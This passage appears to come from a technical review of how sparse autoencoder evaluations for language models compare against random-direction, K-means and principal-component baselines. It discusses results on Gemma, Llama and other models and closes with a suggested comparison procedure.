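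Imperfect directions can also be informative. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) used SAE directions to start a slower method that alternates between finding each direction's strength and improving the directions. On a recovery score where 1 is perfect, directions from a TopK SAE started at 0.87 and random directions at 0.30. The method reached 0.94 within five rounds when it started from the SAE directions, compared with about 50 rounds from random ones.

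### Three frozen baselines

On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** the dictionary's directions are random and never change. The encoder trains normally.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions start at random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. The encoder trains normally.
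- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's directions are random and never change. Only the activation thresholds and the decoder train.

The researchers introduced the soft-frozen version after observing that a JumpReLU SAE already had an FVE of 0.80 after 5% of the training steps, compared with 0.86 at the end. At that early point, most of its directions were still close to where they had started. The researchers suspected that SAEs achieve most of their reconstruction by making small adjustments to random directions, and they call this lazy training.

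They drew the random directions in two ways. Isotropic directions are equally likely to point anywhere. Covariance-matched directions come from a Gaussian with the same covariance as the activations, so they favour directions along which the activations vary a lot. All versions were trained on 500 million tokens of web text and had 32 times as many latents as the activation has dimensions.

Besides FVE, the comparison used three measures. The automated interpretability score here is the accuracy on a detection test. The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that detects a concept, such as a person's profession, from the single latent most associated with it. The editing score, from the RAVEL benchmark, averages success at changing a chosen fact and at leaving other facts unchanged. For example, an edit might transfer latent strengths from "Tokyo" to "Paris" so that the model's output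 places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

The following results are for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three seeds.

| Version | FVE | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder, covariance-matched | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
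| Frozen decoder, isotropic | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.768 | 0.562 |
| Frozen encoder, isotropic | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The interpretability score was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one, from a single run with 200 latents each. Some latents in the restricted SAEs responded to recognisable ideas, such as future events and deadlines. The frozen encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7.

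The results for layer 16 of Llama-3-8B show a larger gap in FVE.

| Version | FVE | Probing, one latent | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.805 | 0.766 | 0.533 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.699 | 0.752 | 0.519 |
| Frozen decoder, covariance-matched | 0.426 | 0.689 | 0.491 |
| Frozen decoder, isotropic | 0.268 | 0.709 | 0.486 |
| Frozen encoder, isotropic | 0.424 | 0.713 | 0.492 |

### Why random directions reconstruct so much

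Random directions gave an FVE of 0.43, but a large random dictionary would do about as well on noise. If the activations were equally likely to point in any direction in 2,304 dimensions, a fixed set of 160 directions would explain 160/2,304, or 7%, of the variance.

An SAE with 73,728 random directions can instead choose, for each activation, the 160 that happen to point most nearly the same way. Each has a cosine similarity of only about 0.066 with the activation. If all 160 have strength 1, their sum extends about 160 × 0.066 = 10.5 along the activation. The parts at right angles to the activation largely cancel, leaving a length of about √160 = 12.6. After scaling the sum to fit the activation as well as possible,

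FVE = 10.5² / (10.5² + 12.6²) ≈ 0.41

Real activations are not isotropic and the frozen decoder is paired with a trained encoder, so the calculated value may be close to the measured 0.43 only by coincidence. Still, the calculation shows why an FVE well above zero is not evidence of meaningful directions. The choice of which latents to activate carries a lot of information by itself, and a larger dictionary offers more choices.

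### Whether the baselines match trained SAEs

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs, citing baseline scores of 0.69 in probing and 0.73 in editing, against 0.72 for the trained SAE on both. But those two baseline scores come from different SAEs. The frozen decoder with covariance-matched directions scores 0.69 in probing but only 0.55 in editing, while the soft-frozen decoder scores 0.73 in editing but only 0.66 in probing. No single baseline in the Gemma table comes close to the trained SAE on every measure.

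The baselines also have a lower FVE than the fully trained SAE. The difference was significant in all 30 tests that Korznikov and colleagues ran, which covered five versions of the baselines, two SAE designs, and three combinations of model and layer. In Gemma, the soft-frozen SAE leaves 21.5% of the variance unexplained, compared with 14.8% for the trained SAE, so its error is 45% larger. In Llama, the soft-frozen SAE's error is 54% larger than the trained SAE's, and the isotropic frozen decoder's error is almost four times as large.

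Results are closer on the other two measures, probing and editing. Trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for probing and in 20 of 30 for editing. Many of the remaining comparisons involve the soft-frozen decoder, which was significantly worse in only two of six comparisons for probing and in none for editing. However, with three seeds, a non-significant difference is weak evidence of equality. The probing scores of trained and soft-frozen SAEs typically vary by 0.03 to 0.04 between seeds, so a gap has to be about 0.06 to reach significance.

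In two of the three settings, the trained SAEs score little better on editing than an edit that changes nothing, so the score can hardly distinguish them from the baselines. An edit that changes nothing should score about 0.5, because it fails to change the chosen fact but leaves all the others alone. The trained SAEs score only 0.53 on Llama and 0.51 at layer 19 of Gemma. One Llama baseline, a JumpReLU SAE with frozen covariance-matched directions, scored 0.485 even though its FVE was 0.000 and its probing accuracy was 50%, the same as guessing. Similar editing scores in these two settings mean that none of the SAEs supports much editing.

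Layer 12 of Gemma is more informative because the trained SAE scores 0.72 there, which is 0.22 above the floor of 0.5. The frozen decoders exceed the floor by only about a quarter as much, while the soft-frozen decoder matches the trained SAE. The soft-frozen result is therefore the study's best evidence that a dictionary of unusual directions can support edits as well as an ordinary dictionary does.

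Interpretability and probing scores are also limited as tests of a frozen decoder, because they depend on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines, and don't use the latent's direction in the dictionary. When the decoder is frozen, the encoder can still learn useful activation patterns. Freezing the encoder is a stricter test for these two measures, and the version with a frozen encoder scored lower on both.

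Noise in the benchmarks makes it even harder to establish equality. Chanin scored one fixed SAE five times with different random seeds and calculated how far apart two single scores must be to differ reliably. The thresholds were 0.035 for probing with one latent, 0.016 for interpretability and 0.004 for the RAVEL editing score. These cover only the randomness of scoring, and differences between training runs add further noise. Trained SAEs win every comparison on squared error, which Chanin also found to separate SAEs more clearly than any other measure.

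Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs, and their results support that narrower conclusion. An arbitrary dictionary can score well on interpretability or probing, so a good score isn't enough to validate a dictionary's directions. The results don't show that training a dictionary adds nothing.

### How much a soft-frozen direction can learn

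A latent can align substantially with a feature even if its direction still has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its random starting direction. Its direction is then d = 0.8r + 0.6u, where r is the starting direction and u can be any unit vector at right angles to r, depending on training. A random direction in 2,304 dimensions is nearly at right angles to any given feature, so u can point almost exactly along the feature. The latent then has a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with the feature, whereas two random directions typically have one of about 0.02.

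Several latents can do better together. If k of them share the same u but have different random parts, adding them reinforces u while the random parts partly cancel. With the best choice of strengths, the squared error in reconstructing a feature of length 1 is

0.64 / (0.64 + 0.36k)

The error is 0.64 with one latent, 0.31 with four and 0.15 with ten. These latents would also be active whenever the feature is present, because the encoder is unrestricted.

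Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an arbitrary feature has a probability below 10⁻³¹⁵ of lying within the permitted range of any latent. They infer that the soft-frozen SAE must work by combining nearly random directions with very small adjustments. But the calculation only rules out a cosine similarity of 0.8 or more with the feature, so the learned parts could still have length 0.6, which is not small.

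Their own test of stricter limits supports this reading. The last row of the next table is the frozen decoder with isotropic directions.

| Minimum cosine with the start | Length of the free part | FVE | Probing, one latent | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fully trained) | Any | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | Up to 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | Up to 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
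| 0.95 | Up to 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen decoder) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Letting each direction move until its cosine with its starting direction falls to 0.95 raises FVE by 0.26 and the editing score by 0.12. Removing the limit adds another 0.16 to FVE but only 0.04 to the editing score. Most of the improvement over random directions therefore comes from the part of each direction that training can change within the limit. The probing score barely changes with the limit, as expected, because it doesn't depend on the decoder.

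The objection about the free part comes from analyzing the geometry and these published scores. As of early December 2026, no published reply to Korznikov and colleagues appears to have raised or tested it. One test would be to remove the random part of each direction in a trained soft-frozen dictionary and see whether the remaining parts resemble the latents of an ordinary SAE.

Independent work shows that the result of a comparison with random directions can reverse when the effect is measured differently. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, removed single latents and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The test compared the rarest tenth of latents in a trained dictionary with equally rare latents in a random one. The trained latents typically had 0.68 times the effect of the random ones, but 1.69 times the effect when it was divided by the size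 of the change to the activation. Both results were statistically significant and came from the same latents.

The choice of token matters as well. Researchers usually remove a latent at the token where it is most active, and that token depends on the dictionary. Noël trained six SAEs from the same starting directions, two of them soft-frozen. In Gemma-2-2B, two of these SAEs agreed on the most active token for only 13.9% of latents. Differences between the SAEs in which latents mattered most accounted for 7.6% of the variance in the measurements, but for practically none once all six used the same tokens. A fair comparison of trained and frozen latents should therefore measure both at the same tokens and account for the size of each change.

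### Clusters

K-means clustering is an even simpler baseline. It sorts the activations into a chosen number of groups and replaces each activation with its group's average. This amounts to a dictionary in which each token activates one latent at a fixed strength, so it cannot combine features.

Heimersheim applied K-means to layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, with about 4,000 or 16,000 clusters to match the number of latents in published SAEs. The clusters explained 72% to 87% of the variance, while SAEs often explain more than 90% using many latents per token. On a quick look, passages in the same cluster seemed to be about related things. Another researcher ran a smaller test on GPT-2, where clusters explained 87% of the variance and an SAE with 32 active latents explained 95%. Heimersheim did not consider his result evidence for or against SAEs.

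A single direction with most of the variance could account for much of this success. At the middle layer of Pythia-70M, PC1 had 82% of the variance in Delisle and Tan's sample. If its share was similar in Heimersheim's sample, a total FVE of 87% would mean a content FVE of only about 28%, and a total of 90% would mean about 45%. Clusters handle massive activations well because one cluster can represent many nearly identical vectors.

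High scores like these do show that the activations are far from isotropic noise. For Gaussian noise with equal variance in d dimensions, M clusters can explain at most

1 − M^(−2/d)

of the variance in new samples. With 16,384 clusters and 512 dimensions, that is less than 4%. The remaining question is whether the clusters reflect groups of related tokens or only a few directions with high variance. Running K-means on Gaussian noise with the same covariance as the activations would separate the two, since such noise has the same dominant directions but no groups.

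### Principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) gives the best possible reconstruction from a fixed set of directions, so comparing SAEs with it tests whether choosing different directions for each token helps. Delisle and Tan compared SAEs that have 64 active latents with two versions of PCA. The fixed version uses the 64 components after PC1 for every token. The adaptive version picks the 64 components with the largest values on each token. The table gives content FVU, so lower is better.

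| Model | Fixed components | Adaptive components | Standard SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.336 | 0.211 | 0.116 |
| GPT-2 | 0.545 | 0.362 | 0.141 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.522 | 0.435 | 0.210 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.693 | 0.585 | 0.247 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.745 | 0.639 | 0.282 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.595 | 0.472 | 0.316 |

The SAEs have 33% to 61% lower content error than the adaptive components across all nine models tested, with the smallest advantage in Qwen. The comparison slightly favours the components, because the SAEs have to use some of their 64 latents to reconstruct PC1. Sparse dictionaries therefore capture structure that the same number of principal components misses, and a dominant PC1 cannot explain the difference.

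Part of the SAEs' advantage may come from having more directions. These SAEs have four latents per dimension, while PCA has only one component per dimension, although each component can take negative values and so covers two opposite directions. A frozen random decoder as wide as the SAE would control for this. Scoring it, the principal components and a trained SAE by content FVE on the same activations would show how much of the advantage comes from the number of directions and how much from learning them.

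### Choosing the random directions

Isotropic directions are a weaker baseline than covariance-matched ones because they contain no information about the activations, including which directions vary most. In Korznikov and colleagues' frozen decoders, matching the covariance raised FVE from 0.430 to 0.570 in Gemma and from 0.268 to 0.426 in Llama, closing about a third of the gap to the trained SAE in both models.

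But the covariance comes from the trained network, so directions drawn from it already reflect something the network learned. A dictionary that only equals this baseline may still describe learned structure, but the comparison gives no evidence that it captures structure beyond the covariance. Matching the covariance can also produce a poor baseline. At layer 12 of Gemma, it reduced the frozen encoder's FVE from 0.475 to 0.112, perhaps because many latents then responded to the same few directions.

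This problem becomes severe when one coordinate or direction accounts for most of the variance. If PC1 has 99.9% of the variance, nearly every random draw is almost parallel to it, so a random dictionary of thousands of directions contains little more than one direction and its opposite.

Reblitz-Richardson encountered this while testing whether directions in chat models lie within a three-dimensional subspace associated with moral content. The test compares each direction's overlap with the subspace to that of covariance-matched random directions. The 95th percentile of the random directions' overlap was 0.92 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.36 in Llama-3.1-8B, so in Qwen even a direction lying almost wholly within the subspace would hardly stand out. The 95th percentile of the cosine similarity between two random directions was 0.995 in Qwen and 0.90 in Llama, compared with 0.26 in OLMo-3-7B, which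 has no dominant coordinate.

His main remedy is to standardise each coordinate, leaving attention sinks out of the calculation, and then recompute the directions and the random baseline. Standardising raised the participation ratio from 1.0 to 39 in Qwen, from 1.5 to 89 in Llama and from 43 to 94 in OLMo. OLMo's results stayed the same, as expected when no coordinate dominates.

An alternative is to remove every coordinate that has more than 5% of the variance, but this can disagree with standardising. In one test, a direction associated with refusing requests had an overlap of 0.20 after standardising, above the control directions' 0.10. Removing the dominant coordinates instead gave it an overlap of 0.21, below the controls' 0.45 to 0.55. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that no correction is reliable where the two disagree, so researchers should measure at a different token or with a different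 text format.

A positive control can reveal when a baseline is unusable. At the last control token before OLMo's answer, moral directions left out when building the subspace overlapped with it by only 0.40 to 0.47, while the 95th percentile for random directions was 0.557. If known members of the subspace score below the random baseline, the test cannot show that some other direction is absent from the subspace. The activations at that token vary in few directions, so random directions easily overlap with any subspace, and standardising hardly helped.

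The similarity between dictionaries from different training runs needs a random baseline too. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that, with limited training compute, reconstruction can seem to have converged while the dictionaries' similarity is still within 1.5% of the value for random directions.

### Running the comparison

Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three frozen baselines with the same data and settings as the SAE under test, and reading the gap on each measure separately instead of declaring an overall pass or fail. The following procedure adds checks for the problems above:

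1. Exclude the start marker and other tokens with massive activations, or use content FVE. In Noël's test of a released SAE for Gemma, including the first position changed FVE from 0.863 to −3.5.
2. Train the frozen decoder with both isotropic and covariance-matched directions. The difference between them shows how much the covariance alone contributes.
3. Train the soft-frozen decoder with at least two limits, such as 0.80 and 0.95, and report how much of each direction was free to change.
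4. Add K-means with as many clusters as the SAE has latents, and adaptive principal components with as many values per token as the SAE has active latents.
5. Find the floor of every measure by scoring a reconstruction that always outputs the mean activation.
6. Use several seeds and report the scores of each baseline in full, without picking the best baseline separately for every measure.

Each SAE in the study took about 12 hours to train on one A100 GPU. Training three seeds of each of the three frozen baselines would therefore add about 108 GPU-hours, and also testing the second type of random direction for the frozen decoder would add another 36.
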